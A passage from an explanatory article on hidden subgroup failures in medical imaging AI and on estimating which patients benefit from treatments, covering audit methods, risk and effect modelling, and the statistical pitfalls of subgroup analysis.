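| Accuracy | 0.61 to 0.92 | 0.80 to 0.95 |
| Sensitivity | 0.10 to 0.98 | 0.39 to 0.60 |
| AUC | 0.67 to 0.89 | 0.82 to 0.91 |

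Some of the difference in accuracy arises because an enlarged heart was more common in some groups than in others. Sensitivity doesn't depend on prevalence, and Bissoto and colleagues take its wide range as evidence that the method exposes failures that metadata misses. The number of groups whose sensitivity differed significantly from that of the remaining images is less striking, at 7 of the 15 discovered groups and 6 of the 17 metadata groups.

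The range itself has a more serious problem. Suppose a model has no weak subgroup, and its films are sorted into one pile that it flagged and another that it didn't. Sensitivity in the flagged pile is 100%, because the model flagged every sick patient in it, and specificity is 0%, because it flagged every healthy one too. In the unflagged pile, sensitivity is 0% and specificity is 100%. Any method that groups images partly by the model's predictions will produce groups that resemble these piles.

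Group A5, which supplies the 0.98, consists almost entirely of patients the model flagged. Its sensitivity was 0.98 and its specificity 0.02, and its only known characteristic is that the model gave its members high scores. Its accuracy of 0.61 is therefore roughly the share of its positive results that were right. The overall figures imply that this share was a little under 60% across the whole test set, so by that measure A5's positive results are ordinary and the model does not do unusually badly on these patients.

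A5 also had the lowest AUC, at 0.67, and the study reports no other significant AUC gap. But choosing images with similar scores tends to lower the AUC too, because it leaves the model less range in which to rank them.

The low end of the range is somewhat more informative. Group A0, which contains an excess of men with a high body mass index, had a sensitivity of 0.10 and an AUC of 0.77. The group's description doesn't include high or low predictions, so this may be a real weakness. The sensitivity estimate is imprecise, with an interval from about zero to 0.20. Bissoto and colleagues suggest sending such patients for manual assessment, which seems a sensible precaution with a model that misses half of all cases.

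A fairer test of the method would be to form the groups without using predictions, or to compare each group with randomly chosen images that have the same spread of scores. If the gaps remained, they would have to come from something in the images.

Seven of the 15 group descriptions include the word "unknown", and that is all the description of group A6 says. Sensitivity in that group was 0.22. Groups A1 and A13 differ by 6 points in accuracy, although both consist of films taken from the side and have similar profiles. A hospital can still act on an unexplained group, because the algorithm can assign each new film to a group and warn the doctor. But the hospital can't tell whether the cause is a fault in the images, a type of patient or a quirk of the clustering, so the only remedy it can choose is caution.

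The groups also depend on the model that supplies the embeddings. When Bissoto and colleagues replaced CLIP with BiomedCLIP, which learned from medical images and text, the gaps were about as large but the groups were different. Four were now associated with lung disease, compared with none before. Both versions produced a group of high predictions and a group in which pacemakers were common. An auditor should probably give the most weight to groups that reappear when the embeddings change.

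### Testing the search on planted failures

Nobody knows the true hidden subgroups in a real dataset, so researchers also plant some and check whether the algorithm recovers them. Bissoto and colleagues added a hospital tag and bright vertical lines to chest X-rays, putting each mark on 80% of the positive films and 20% of the negative ones. A model trained on these films learned to rely on the marks. The discovery method separated all four combinations of marks and found larger performance gaps than an auditor who knew about only one mark would have seen. The test was easy because the researchers chose marks with a strong effect.

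Liu and colleagues planted more realistic failures in another chest X-ray collection. They trained one model on data in which tubes and other devices mostly appeared in patients without a pneumothorax, another on data with very few side views of enlarged hearts, and a third on data in which 30% of the positive labels on frontal films were wrong. They repeated each experiment 100 times. To score a discovered group, they took the ten films most firmly assigned to it and measured what share belonged to the planted group.

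With image embeddings alone, this share was 57% for the devices, 62% for the side views and 67% for the wrong labels. The baseline, the share of all misread films that belonged to the planted group, was 47%, 30% and 67%. The search therefore helped most with the rare side views and not at all with the wrong labels. Adding metadata raised the figure for side views to 76%, but hospitals record the view, so this subgroup was not really hidden.

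These conditions were also favourable. The planted subgroup always made up a fifth of the test set, and Liu and colleagues used only models whose accuracy differed by at least 10 points between films with and without the planted feature. A real subgroup may be much smaller, so a search that finds no subgroup is only weak evidence that none exists.

### Missing metadata and faults in the signal

Sometimes an auditor knows which features matter, but the hospital hasn't recorded them. *Beyond Metadata* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called CAPRA for this situation. The auditor lists the features, such as age band, sex or image quality, and separate models estimate each one from the image. CAPRA uses a small set of images with recorded metadata to check how reliable these estimates are, and adjusts their confidence to match. The auditor can then compare performance across the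 estimated groups. On a collection of retinal photographs, most of the benefit came once 2% to 5% of the images had metadata.

Groups formed in this way are much easier to interpret than unlabelled clusters. CAPRA's groups matched the feature most closely tied to failure for 83% of retinal photographs and 82% of skin photographs, compared with 38% and 29% for clusters based on the images alone. On chest X-rays, CAPRA did slightly worse than those clusters, at 71% against 72%. The feature that produced the widest gap also differed by task. It was age for retinal photographs and the lesion's position on the body for skin photographs.

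Errors in the estimated features make a gap look smaller than it is. Suppose a model is right for 90% of one group and 60% of another of equal size, and the estimate puts a random fifth of each group's patients in the other group. The measured scores would be 84% and 66%, so the gap would look like 18 points instead of 30. CAPRA is also limited to the features on its list, so it would not have found the pacemakers in CheXpert Plus unless somebody had thought to list them.

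*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (Halimi, Themyr and Abreu, 2026) looks for faults in the image signal, such as blur, noise or the characteristic texture of a particular machine. It argues that embeddings are poorly suited to finding these faults, because training teaches a network to ignore such details. Its method uses a Fourier transform to separate each image into coarse and fine patterns, measures how much of the signal lies at each level of detail, and groups images whose signal is spread across those levels in a similar way.

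The method forms its groups without using predictions or diagnoses, so it avoids the problem with group A5. Halimi and colleagues also compared their groups with random ones of the same size and the same mix of sick and healthy patients. The AUC varied more between the spectral groups than between the random ones, in some cases nearly twice as much.

They trained their models on films from one source and tested them on films from three others. For fluid around the lungs in one of these collections, the worst spectral group had an AUC of 0.645, while groups defined by age, sex and view ranged from 0.82 to 0.86. This comparison makes the method look better than it is, because the researchers picked the worst group after seeing the results on the same films. The images with the most unusual profiles had a lower AUC than average in seven of nine comparisons and a higher one in the other two,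 so an unusual profile is a reason to check a film but does not show that the model is wrong. Doctors may also struggle to use the groups, because the images in each group shared no obvious visual or demographic feature. The researchers work at AZmed, a radiology AI company.

### A model that held up

A program can avoid hidden weaknesses of this kind. In *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?* (*BMJ Open*, 2021), Seah, Tang and colleagues tested a commercial chest X-ray program trained to recognise 124 findings, including chest drains, on 2,557 studies labelled by three specialist radiologists. The program's AUC for simple pneumothorax was 0.981 overall and 0.986 among patients without a drain, the group on which the earlier public model had scored 0.77.

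The program also performed well among patients without fractures, patients without air under the skin, and patients who were not upright for the X-ray. The last group had the lowest AUC, at 0.968, and was the only one of the four subgroups that the training labels did not cover. Seah and colleagues take this as circumstantial evidence that detailed labels help, but they also point out that a pneumothorax is harder to see when the patient is lying down. The program did at least as well on tension pneumothorax, the more dangerous form, although there were only 49 cases.

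Annalise.ai, which made the program, paid for the study, and nine of the eleven authors were its employees or on secondment to it. Oakden-Rayner, also an author, declared no competing interest. The test data came from the same population as the training data, so the study does not show how the program would do elsewhere.

The study also compared subgroups only by AUC. The hip-fracture model had similar AUCs across its subgroups too, but it still missed far more of the subtle fractures at its working cut-off. A hospital considering the pneumothorax program would want to know the program's sensitivity in patients without drains, at the cut-off the hospital would use. That group had only 65 simple pneumothoraces, so the estimate would be imprecise. The study covered only four subgroups, all of which researchers had thought to check. The result is good evidence that developers can fix a known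 weakness, but it provides little evidence about weaknesses that nobody has suspected.

### Repairing a weak subgroup

Once someone has identified the subgroup, more detailed labels are the most direct remedy. A model is less likely to confuse drains with pneumothoraces if each has its own label. *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs* describes a prototype trained partly on outlines drawn around the detached lining of the lung, which direct the training towards the disease itself. This approach is expensive because specialists have to draw the outlines by hand.

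Developers can also change what the training rewards. Ordinary training minimises the average error, in which each subgroup counts in proportion to its share of the data. If bedside films are a tenth of the data, they get a tenth of the weight. Group-robust training, of which the standard form is GroupDRO, instead minimises the error of whichever group is currently doing worst:

ordinary training: minimise w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ + … + wₖLₖ

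worst-group training: minimise the largest of L₁, L₂, …, Lₖ

Here w is a group's share of the training data and L is its average loss, the penalty for wrong or unsure answers. The method requires a group label for each image, and discovered groups can provide these labels. Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020), in *No Subclass Left Behind*, report that training with discovered groups raised accuracy on the worst subclass by up to 15 points.

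Bissoto and colleagues tried this with the group in which pacemakers were common. Balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) on pacemaker patients rose from 70.0% to 73.2%. They had only 200 test images with pacemaker labels, and a score from so few images is uncertain by at least 6 points in either direction, so the gain is encouraging but could be noise.

*Fairness Beyond Demographics* (Masroor, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared training on clusters of similar-looking images with training on demographic groups, using skin photographs and mammograms. Using clusters instead of demographic groups reduced the AUC gap between demographic groups for five of six training methods, from 0.082 to 0.067 with the best method. With the sixth, the gap grew from 0.095 to 0.106.

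Masroor and colleagues also prove that if each demographic group consists of whole clusters, its average loss can't exceed that of the worst cluster, because an average can't be larger than its largest component. But their measurements show that the clusters matched sex, age and skin type only weakly, so the condition doesn't hold in their data and the proof doesn't explain the improvement. The evidence for the method is the measured gains, which are modest.

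Repairing a model can also make other patients worse off. Li and colleagues added CAPRA's groups to five training methods on three datasets. Accuracy in the worst group rose in 14 of the 15 combinations, but balanced accuracy across all patients fell in four. The largest fall, from 89.5% to 81.0%, was on chest X-rays with a method that had been doing well without CAPRA. Accuracy in the worst group also fell there. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also warn that showing a model extra examples of one weak subgroup can reduce its performance on others. A hospital that receives a repaired model therefore needs to repeat the subgroup audit, including for the groups that passed the first time.

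## Estimating which patients a treatment helps

An auditor can check every answer a diagnostic program gives, because each film has a correct reading. We can't check a treatment's effect on a patient this way, because if she takes a drug and survives, we can't observe what would have happened without it. Researchers therefore assign the treatment at random and compare outcomes between the patients who get it and those who don't, which gives an estimate of its average effect. To find out whether the effect differs between kinds of patient, they have to repeat the comparison within each kind, which leaves fewer patients in each comparison.

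### Measures of benefit

Baseline risk is a patient's chance of the bad outcome without the treatment. The absolute risk reduction is the number of percentage points by which the treatment lowers that risk, and the relative risk reduction is the same fall as a fraction of baseline risk. In the GUSTO-I heart-attack trial, tPA lowered mortality from 7.3% to 6.3%, an absolute reduction of 1.0 point and a relative reduction of 1.0 ÷ 7.3, or about 14%.

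The number needed to treat is 1 divided by the absolute reduction in risk. For GUSTO-I it is 1 ÷ 0.01, so doctors would have to give 100 patients tPA instead of streptokinase to prevent one death. The number is 500 in the quarter of patients at lowest risk, where the benefit was 0.2 percentage points, and about 42 in the quarter at highest risk, where the benefit was 2.4 points.

Heterogeneity of treatment effect (HTE) is variation between patients in the size or direction of a treatment's effect. Kent, Paulus and colleagues (2020) point out in *The Predictive Approaches to Treatment effect Heterogeneity (PATH) Statement* that HTE depends on the scale of measurement, so an effect can be constant on one scale and vary on another. If a drug cuts everyone's risk by a quarter, its relative effect is the same for all, but the risk falls by 10 percentage points for a patient who started at 40%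 and by one point for a patient who started at 4%.

The same pattern appears in a real trial of lifestyle change and the drug metformin for preventing diabetes, which Kent, van Klaveren and colleagues (2020) re-analysed in *The PATH Statement Explanation and Elaboration Document*. The absolute benefit of both treatments varied substantially with baseline risk, while the relative benefit varied significantly for only one of them. The absolute benefit is what matters to a patient deciding whether to accept side effects and expense. The PATH Statement calls variation in a treatment's effect clinically important when absolute benefits differ enough to change the right decision for some patients.

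### Why the typical patient may not benefit

Suppose a treatment removes a fraction r of each patient's baseline risk b, and also causes serious harm in a fraction h of patients, whatever their baseline risk. If we count the harm as equal in badness to the outcome, then:

risk with treatment = (1 − r)b + h

absolute benefit = b − [(1 − r)b + h] = rb − h

Only the first term grows with baseline risk. The treatment breaks even for a patient whose baseline risk is h ÷ r and does net harm to anyone whose risk is lower.

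Kent, Rothwell and colleagues work through invented trials of this kind in *Assessing and reporting heterogeneity in treatment effects in clinical trials* (2010). The treatment cuts risk by 25% but causes two serious adverse events per 1,000 patients a year, or 1% over five years. The break-even risk is therefore 1% ÷ 25% = 4%. In their second scenario, three quarters of the patients are well below that level.

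| | Risk without treatment | Risk with treatment | Absolute benefit | Number needed to treat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower-risk 75% | 2% | 2.5% | −0.5 points | None (one extra event per 200 treated) |
| Higher-risk 25% | 30% | 23.5% | 6.5 points | 15 |
| Whole trial | 9% | 7.75% | 1.25 points | 80 |

In a hypothetical group of 4,000 such patients, treatment raises the number of events among the 3,000 at lower risk from 60 to 75 and lowers it among the 1,000 at higher risk from 300 to 235. The total falls from 360 to 310, so the trial is positive, and treating everybody is better than treating nobody. But treatment makes the 3,000 at lower risk slightly worse off. Treating only the 1,000 at higher risk would prevent 65 events instead of 50, with a quarter of the prescriptions.

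Their first scenario is milder. The lower-risk patients start at 4%, exactly the break-even point, and gain nothing. The higher-risk patients go from 20% to 16%, and the whole trial goes from 8% to 7%. (The paper prints 20 as the number needed to treat for the higher-risk group, but a reduction of 4 points makes it 25.)

The gap between 2% and 30% is realistic. Kent and colleagues reported in 2010 that outcome rates in the highest-risk quarter of large trials are often 5 to 20 times those in the lowest-risk quarter. When a minority of patients suffers most of the events, the average risk and average benefit are both higher than the typical patient's.

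A fixed harm also makes the relative benefit vary. Dividing rb − h by b gives a net relative reduction of r − h/b. In the second scenario, this is 22% for the higher-risk patients and −25% for the others. A trialist seeing these figures might conclude that the drug works differently in the two groups, even though its effect on the disease is the same in both.

### Predicting risk first

The PATH Statement came from a panel of 16 experts, and describes two ways to look for such differences. Risk modelling, the one the panel mostly recommends, has three steps:

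1. Take a model that predicts the trial's main outcome from several features at once, such as age, diabetes and heart rate, and calculate every patient's baseline risk.
2. Sort the patients into groups by predicted risk, often quarters, and compare treated with untreated patients inside each group. Report absolute and relative benefits, along with serious harms.
3. Test whether the relative effect changes with risk, using each patient's risk score rather than the groups.

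The third step fits this equation, in which f turns a score into a probability, T is 1 for treated patients and 0 for the rest, and s is the risk score:

risk = f(α + β₁T + β₂s + δsT)

If δ is zero, the treatment has the same relative effect at every level of risk. In a logistic regression, that effect is an odds ratio. But the absolute benefit still varies with risk.

The RITA-3 trial compared early invasive treatment with a more conservative approach in 1,810 patients with acute coronary syndrome (a heart attack or threatened heart attack). Applying the method to this trial showed that the half of patients at lowest risk gained nothing, while the eighth at highest risk gained a great deal. The average benefit was close to the benefit in the second-highest risk quarter. A fixed risk from the procedure would produce this pattern, as in the formula above.

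Ordinary subgroup analysis compares patients on one feature at a time, such as sex or age, so it tends to miss these differences. Two groups that differ on one feature usually overlap heavily in overall risk, so their absolute benefits look alike. Trialists may then report a "consistent" effect because the groups were too similar.

The panel prefers a risk model built on other patients. If no good one exists, researchers can build a model on the trial itself, using both arms and without using treatment as a predictor. They should not build it on the untreated arm alone. If several untreated smokers died by chance, a model built on that arm would exaggerate the danger of smoking. Treated smokers would then do better than predicted, even on a useless drug, and the drug would seem to help patients whom the model rates as high-risk.

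Risk modelling is most useful when a trial has established an overall benefit, the treatment's harms or burdens are serious enough to nearly balance that benefit, and baseline risk varies widely between patients. The model's inputs must also be available to doctors in routine care. Anyone relying on the results should first check that the model's predictions match outcomes in their own patients, since a patient whose risk is 3% may get a treatment that harms her if the model predicts 10%.

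### What risk models have found

*Predictive Modeling of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in RCTs* (Selby, Maas and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 65 reports, covering 162 trials, that cited the PATH Statement and used models with several features to look for HTE. In one of these trials, outpatients with cancer took either the blood thinner apixaban or a placebo to prevent clots in the veins. Apixaban roughly halved the rate of clots overall, but the 67% of patients whose predicted risk of a clot was below 8% got no benefit from it and had more bleeding. A doctor who relied on the overall result and prescribed apixaban to every eligible patient would have been wrong about two patients in three.

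Surgery for localised prostate cancer comes closer to the simple formula. In two trials, removing the prostate lowered the rate of death from the cancer by about 45%, and this relative reduction did not vary significantly with baseline risk. For the quarter of today's patients at lowest risk, the same relative reduction would lower 15-year mortality from the cancer by about 0.2 percentage points. Few of those men would consider that worth an operation, but men at higher risk could benefit substantially.

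The patients at highest risk do not always benefit most from a treatment. Of the 31 risk analyses in the review, 23 reported some form of HTE. In 13 of these, only the absolute benefit varied, as the formula implies when r is constant. In five, the relative benefit was also larger at higher risk. The other five were exceptions to the pattern of greater benefit at higher risk, because the relative benefit was confined to the middle of the risk range in three and to the lowest-risk patients in two.

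| Treatment | Who benefited |
|---|---|
| Implanted defibrillators for heart failure | Mostly the third and fourth fifths by risk |
| Nurse-led follow-up after sepsis | The middle two quarters |
| Vitamin A for extremely premature infants | The lower-risk half, with no sign of benefit in the highest quarter |
| Full-dose heparin for hospitalised COVID-19 patients | The 60% at lower risk, with apparent harm in the top 30% |

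Selby and colleagues suggest that in the first three trials, where the bad outcome was common, the patients at highest risk had irreversible disease or other conditions that the treatment could not affect. A defibrillator corrects a dangerous heart rhythm but can't save a patient who is dying of something else. The heparin result has a different explanation. Breathing trouble at the start was the strongest predictor of a bad outcome, and it also changed what heparin did, so the risk score was partly a proxy for breathing trouble.

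For this reason, researchers shouldn't estimate a patient's benefit simply by multiplying a trial's overall relative reduction by that patient's baseline risk. The PATH panel's companion document describes a constant relative effect as a strong assumption and advises checking it in trial data. In these four trials, choosing patients by their high baseline risk would have given the treatment to the wrong people, although it is reasonable to predict that high-risk patients will benefit most when nobody has checked yet.

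### Predicting the effect itself

Two patients can have the same baseline risk for different reasons, and a treatment may help only one of them. Effect modelling tries to capture this by letting each feature change the treatment's effect directly. With features x₁ to xₚ:

risk = f(α + βT + β₁x₁ + … + βₚxₚ + δ₁x₁T + … + δₚxₚT)

Each δ is an interaction, the amount by which a feature strengthens or weakens the treatment's effect. To predict a patient's benefit, researchers calculate her risk twice, with T = 0 and T = 1, and subtract. The difference is the predicted average benefit for people who share her recorded features, and her own benefit may differ.

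Steroids for pneumonia show why effect modelling can be worth the trouble. A risk model put 36% of patients at such low risk that steroids would barely help them. In an effect model built on data from the same six trials, the benefit depended mainly on C-reactive protein, a blood marker of inflammation that the risk model had left out. Nearly half of the patients had lower levels and could expect no benefit. The effect model also performed better in two further trials. But of the seven reports in the review that used both kinds of model on the same data, this was the only one in which effect modelling added anything new.

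A causal forest uses many decision trees instead of an equation. Each tree splits patients by features such as age or cholesterol, and the algorithm chooses splits that make the treatment effect differ as much as possible between the branches. A common safeguard is to use some patients to choose the splits and others to estimate the effect in each branch. The forest then averages the estimates over all the trees.

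Both versions are prone to overfitting, in which a model fits chance patterns in one dataset. In the typical effect analysis in the review, researchers considered 17 features that might change the treatment's effect. If none of them did, and the researchers tested each one separately at the usual 5% level, they would have about a 58% chance of finding at least one "significant" interaction (assuming independent tests). The PATH Statement warns that such models can appear to show benefit and harm even for a treatment that does nothing.

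The panel therefore recommends effect modelling when earlier evidence has made an interaction highly credible, a situation it expects to be rare. It advises against picking interactions by their p-values, and against ordinary regression that doesn't pull uncertain estimates towards zero. Researchers also need to test how well the model predicts benefit. A high AUC for predicting heart attacks shows that a model can rank patients by risk, but the same model may be useless for predicting who will benefit from a drug.

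### Two analyses of the same blood-pressure trials

Two large trials, SPRINT and ACCORD-BP, compared intensive blood-pressure treatment (a systolic target below 120) with standard treatment (a target below 140). SPRINT enrolled 9,361 people without diabetes, and the intensive group had a 25% lower risk of the main outcome, a combination of heart attacks, strokes and similar events. ACCORD-BP enrolled 4,733 people with type 2 diabetes, and the reduction was 12%, with a confidence interval from a 27% reduction to a 6% increase.

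*Machine-learning-based high-benefit approach versus conventional high-risk approach* (Inoue, Athey and Tsugawa, 2023) pooled 10,672 participants from the two trials and trained a causal forest to predict how much each person would benefit over three years. It then compared two policies for choosing who gets intensive treatment. Treating everyone with a systolic pressure of at least 130 gave an average benefit of 1.65 points among those treated, while treating everyone with a predicted benefit above zero gave 9.36 points.

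These figures are hard to reconcile with the trials' own results. In the pooled data, 9.3% of people on standard treatment had a cardiovascular event, against 7.7% on intensive treatment, an overall benefit of 1.6 points. The forest predicted a benefit for 80% of participants. If those people truly gained 9.36 points on average, intensive treatment must have raised the risk for the other 20% by about 30 points to bring the overall benefit down to 1.6. That would mean an extra cardiovascular event in nearly one in three of them. It is far more likely that the analysis exaggerated the differences between patients.

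Yadlowsky, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Treatment Prioritization Rules via Rank-Weighted Average Treatment Effects*, put a causal forest through a harder test. They trained it on one trial and checked it on the other, so accidents in the first could not flatter it in the second. Their measure starts by ranking patients by predicted benefit. For any fraction u of patients at the top of the ranking:

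TOC(u) = average effect in the top fraction u − average effect in everyone

The area under this curve from u = 0 to u = 1 summarises the ranking. It is zero if the ranking is unrelated to benefit, and positive if the patients ranked highest gain more than average.

For a forest trained on ACCORD-BP and tested on SPRINT, the area was 1.64, with an interval from −4.05 to 7.34. When the trials were swapped, it was −3.6, with an interval from −15.32 to 8.12. Neither result is distinguishable from zero. A second effect model and three risk scores, including the Framingham score that doctors use to predict heart disease, did no better. Yadlowsky and colleagues also wrote to researchers who had earlier reported heterogeneous treatment effects (HTE) in these trials, and found problems that would tend to invalidate some of those reports.

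This doesn't prove that everyone benefits equally. The intervals are wide, and a ranking that is right for people with diabetes might still fail in people without it. With enough data, the method can detect differences. In an advertising experiment with 320,000 people for training and as many for testing, it clearly identified who responded more. Medical trials are rarely even a tenth of that size.

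In *The High-benefit Approach* (2025), Inoue still argues for choosing patients by predicted benefit. The aim is sensible, since patients want a drug to benefit them. But a doctor can't act on such a prediction until it has proved accurate in patients whose data weren't used to build the model, and in these two trials it has not.

### How often the claims are credible

Selby and colleagues used published credibility criteria to score every claim in their review that a treatment's effect varied among patients. A claim scores higher if it comes from a small number of comparisons, has prior evidence behind it and is supported by a convincing statistical test.

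| | Risk modelling | Effect modelling |
|---|---|---|
| Analyses | 31 | 41 |
| Claimed HTE | 23 | 31 |
| Claim judged credible | 20 (87%) | 10 (32%) |
| Credible and clinically important | 15 | 9 |

The last row adds up to 24, which the review gives as 24 of its 65 reports, although the pneumonia report appears in both columns. More than a third of the reports found differences large enough to affect treatment. The share among all such analyses is probably lower, because two of the review's four authors had helped produce the PATH Statement and journals may be more willing to publish models that find differences.

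The contrast between 87% and 32% is partly due to the scoring criteria. A risk analysis will nearly always do well on them because it tests one score, chosen in advance, with a strong theoretical reason to expect larger absolute benefits at higher risk. The reviewers accepted a risk analysis of the SPRINT trial as credible, for example, yet Yadlowsky and colleagues could not show that risk scores ranked the same trial's patients by benefit. The two results are compatible, because the estimates for the risk scores leaned in the expected direction but had wide uncertainty. But a "credible" finding in this table can be a pattern that the arithmetic predicts and that the trial had too few patients to confirm.

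For effect models, credibility depended mostly on external validation. Ten analyses tested their predicted benefits on patients from outside the original data, and the reviewers judged nine of them credible. They judged only one of the 21 that claimed HTE without such a test credible. This again partly reflects the scoring, which gave a successful outside test a lot of weight, but the reviewers had good reason for that because effect models can give inconsistent results. Two teams analysed the same trial of the blood thinner dabigatran. One reported significant HTE, while the other applied four machine-learning algorithms and found none. In another report, some algorithms gave different answers when the researchers changed only the random number that started the calculation.

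### Trials with no overall effect

A treatment that helps half of its patients and harms the other half could show no average effect, so after a disappointing trial it is tempting to look for a subgroup that benefits. *The Tip of the Iceberg*, a commentary from May 2026, argues that decades of negative trials in intensive care probably reflect such a mix of patients. A diagnosis such as sepsis covers patients with different underlying biology. In breast cancer, by comparison, doctors choose the drug trastuzumab for tumours that carry the HER2 marker.

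The PATH panel is much warier. Its companion document cites a study in which risk modelling yielded nothing clinically useful in any of 18 trials without an overall effect. By contrast, 11 of the 12 effect analyses of null trials in Selby's review reported HTE, but the reviewers found only three of those claims credible. One of the three concerned oxygen targets for patients on ventilators. A model built on one trial identified some patients who did better with a lower target and others who did better with a higher one, and the pattern held in a second trial. So the commentary may well be right about some treatments, but a null result is weak evidence of hidden benefit until a second trial confirms who benefits.

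The panel makes an exception for treatments that can both prevent and cause the outcome, such as clot-dissolving drugs for stroke, which can restore blood flow to the brain or make it bleed. *Beyond One-Variable-at-a-Time Subgroup Analyses* (Huber, Beilstein and colleagues, 2025) re-analysed data from 3,010 patients in the Third International Stroke Trial, which tested one such drug, alteplase. The share of patients alive and independent after six months was 1.5 percentage points lower with alteplase (interval from 4.9 points lower to 1.9 points higher), so the trial showed no overall benefit on this outcome.

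Huber and colleagues then predicted each patient's chance of a good recovery without using the treatment as an input. The effect of alteplase varied with that chance more than luck would easily explain (p = 0.0003). It may have helped the half of patients with the poorest outlook and harmed the quarter with the best. That fits the formula, since patients who are likely to recover anyway have little to gain and can still have a bleed. But the model came from the trial's own data, and the estimates for individual quarters are uncertain. The result therefore supports looking for the same pattern in other trials more than it supports withholding alteplase from patients with mild strokes.

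### Using health records instead of trials

Trials are usually too small to measure benefit precisely within each risk group, but insurance records cover many more people. *A standardized framework for risk-based assessment of treatment effect heterogeneity* (Rekkas, van Klaveren and colleagues, 2023) compared two kinds of blood-pressure drug, thiazide diuretics and ACE inhibitors, in three American insurance databases with about 1.6 million patients in all. Among Medicaid patients, thiazides prevented more heart attacks over two years. The advantage was 0.25 percentage points for patients whose predicted risk was below 1%, and 1.57 percentage points for those above 1.5%.

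But doctors chose each patient's drug instead of assigning it at random. Rekkas and colleagues adjusted for recorded differences between patients on the two drugs, then checked the adjustment on 76 outcomes that neither drug should affect. In the largest database, thiazides appeared to raise the risk of many of these outcomes, a sign that the patients still differed in ways the adjustment had missed. High-risk patients in that database differed so much between the two drugs that the researchers left out their results. The Medicaid figures passed the check on unrelated outcomes, although a few patient characteristics stayed slightly unbalanced in the two lower-risk groups. So even with a million records, a doctor may be unsure whether a drug works better in one group or only appears to because different patients got it.

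## Telling a real subgroup difference from chance

If researchers split a record into enough groups, some group will do badly by luck, even when the treatment or program works equally well for everyone. The best-known example comes from the Second International Study of Infarct Survival (ISIS-2), a trial of a month of daily aspirin after a suspected heart attack. Peto (2011) reports in *Current misconception 3* that 804 of 8,587 patients given aspirin died of vascular causes within a month, compared with 1,016 of 8,600 not given it. If aspirin did nothing, chance would produce a gap that large less than once in a million trials.

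According to Testing Treatments' *The perils and pitfalls of subgroup analysis*, the editors of the *Lancet* wanted to publish a table of results by subgroup. The researchers agreed on condition that the table's first line compared patients by birth sign. Among patients born under Libra or Gemini, 150 died with aspirin and 147 without it. Among those born under the other ten signs, 654 died with aspirin and 869 without it.

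The researchers got this result by looking at all twelve star signs and then combining the two where aspirin seemed to do nothing. Each sign had about 1,430 patients. If aspirin worked equally well under every sign, a typical sign would have about 67 deaths with aspirin and 85 without. Chance typically shifts that gap of 18 deaths by about 12 in either direction, so any one sign has about a 6% chance of showing no benefit, and the chance that at least one of the twelve shows none is about 55%.

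Doctors have acted on findings that were no stronger. In a 1978 trial of 585 patients who had had a transient ischaemic attack, or mini-stroke, aspirin seemed to prevent strokes in men but not in women. Only 179 of the patients were women. The FDA then approved aspirin for this purpose in men only, and did not include women until 1998, according to *A Critical Examination of Subgroup Analyses*. Later trials did not confirm the difference between the sexes.

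### False alarms add up

A test at the usual 5% level gives a false alarm one time in 20 when there is no real difference. For k independent tests:

chance of at least one false alarm = 1 − 0.95ᵏ

Twelve independent tests, each with a 5% significance threshold, have a 46% chance of producing at least one false alarm when there are no real differences. ENOS, a stroke trial, had 15 tests of whether the treatment's effect differed between subgroups, and *The hazards of chasing subgroups in neutral stroke trials* puts its chance of a false alarm at more than 50%. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With ten tests, a result counts as significant only if its p-value is below 0.005.

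A very large sample does not prevent these false alarms. Austin, Mamdani and colleagues (2006), in *Testing multiple statistical hypotheses resulted in spurious associations*, randomly split all 10.7 million adults in Ontario into two halves. In the first half, they searched common reasons for emergency admission until they had found, for each star sign, two that were significantly more common among people born under it. They then tested these 24 links in the other half, where only two were significant, gut bleeding in Leos and upper-arm fractures in Sagittarians. About one of the 24 would pass such a test by chance, and neither link remained significant after a correction for the number of tests.

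### Why differences are hard to detect

A treatment can have a significant effect in one subgroup and not in another without the effects being different, though researchers who test each subgroup separately often conclude that they differ. Suppose a drug lowers risk by 5 percentage points in men and 3 in women, and each estimate has a standard error of 2 points. The result for men is significant (5 ÷ 2 = 2.5 standard errors from zero) and the result for women is not (1.5). But the difference between the two estimates is 2 points, with a standard error of √(2² + 2²) = 2.8, so chance alone could easily produce it.

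This mistake is easy to make even in a well-designed trial. If a trial is just large enough to have an 80% chance of detecting its overall effect, a test on half the patients has about a 51% chance of detecting that effect. When the true effect is identical in both halves, exactly one half will show a significant result about half the time. Brookes, Whitley and colleagues (2001), in *Subgroup analyses in randomised controlled trials*, simulated trials with no true difference between subgroups. Testing each subgroup separately falsely indicated a difference in 7% to 66% of the trials, depending on whether the treatment worked overall. Testing the difference directly (an interaction test) did so in the expected 5%.

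The interaction test gives fewer false alarms, but it needs far more patients. The statistician Andrew Gelman explains why in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023). Suppose N patients divide evenly between two treatments and two subgroups, and outcomes within each group have a standard deviation of s. The overall effect compares two averages of N/2 patients each, while the interaction combines four averages of N/4 patients each:

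standard error of the overall effect = √(s²/(N/2) + s²/(N/2)) = 2s/√N

standard error of the interaction = √(4 × s²/(N/4)) = 4s/√N

The interaction is also likely to be smaller than the overall effect. If it is half the size and has twice the standard error, it is a quarter as many standard errors from zero, so the trial needs 4² = 16 times as many patients to detect it as reliably. In general, if the interaction is r times the overall effect, the sample has to be 4/r² times as large. The table shows this for an average effect of 20.

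| Effect in the two subgroups | Interaction | Sample needed, relative to the overall effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 40 | 40 | Same size |
| 10 and 30 | 20 | 4 times |
| 15 and 25 | 10 | 16 times |
| 18 and 22 | 4 | 100 times |

A trial with an 80% chance of detecting the overall effect has only a 10% chance of detecting an interaction half that size. A non-significant interaction test can therefore give "a false sense of consistency", as *Subgroup analyses in confirmatory clinical trials* warns. If the trial does detect the interaction, the estimate will on average be more than three times too large, because only an exaggerated estimate can reach significance in a trial of that size.

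An interaction test also doesn't protect against chance findings if researchers choose the groups after seeing the results. Comparing aspirin's effect in Libra and Gemini patients with its effect in everyone else gives a p-value of about 0.01. But there are 66 ways to pick two signs out of twelve, and the researchers picked the most extreme pair.

### Peto's rule and planned risk analysis

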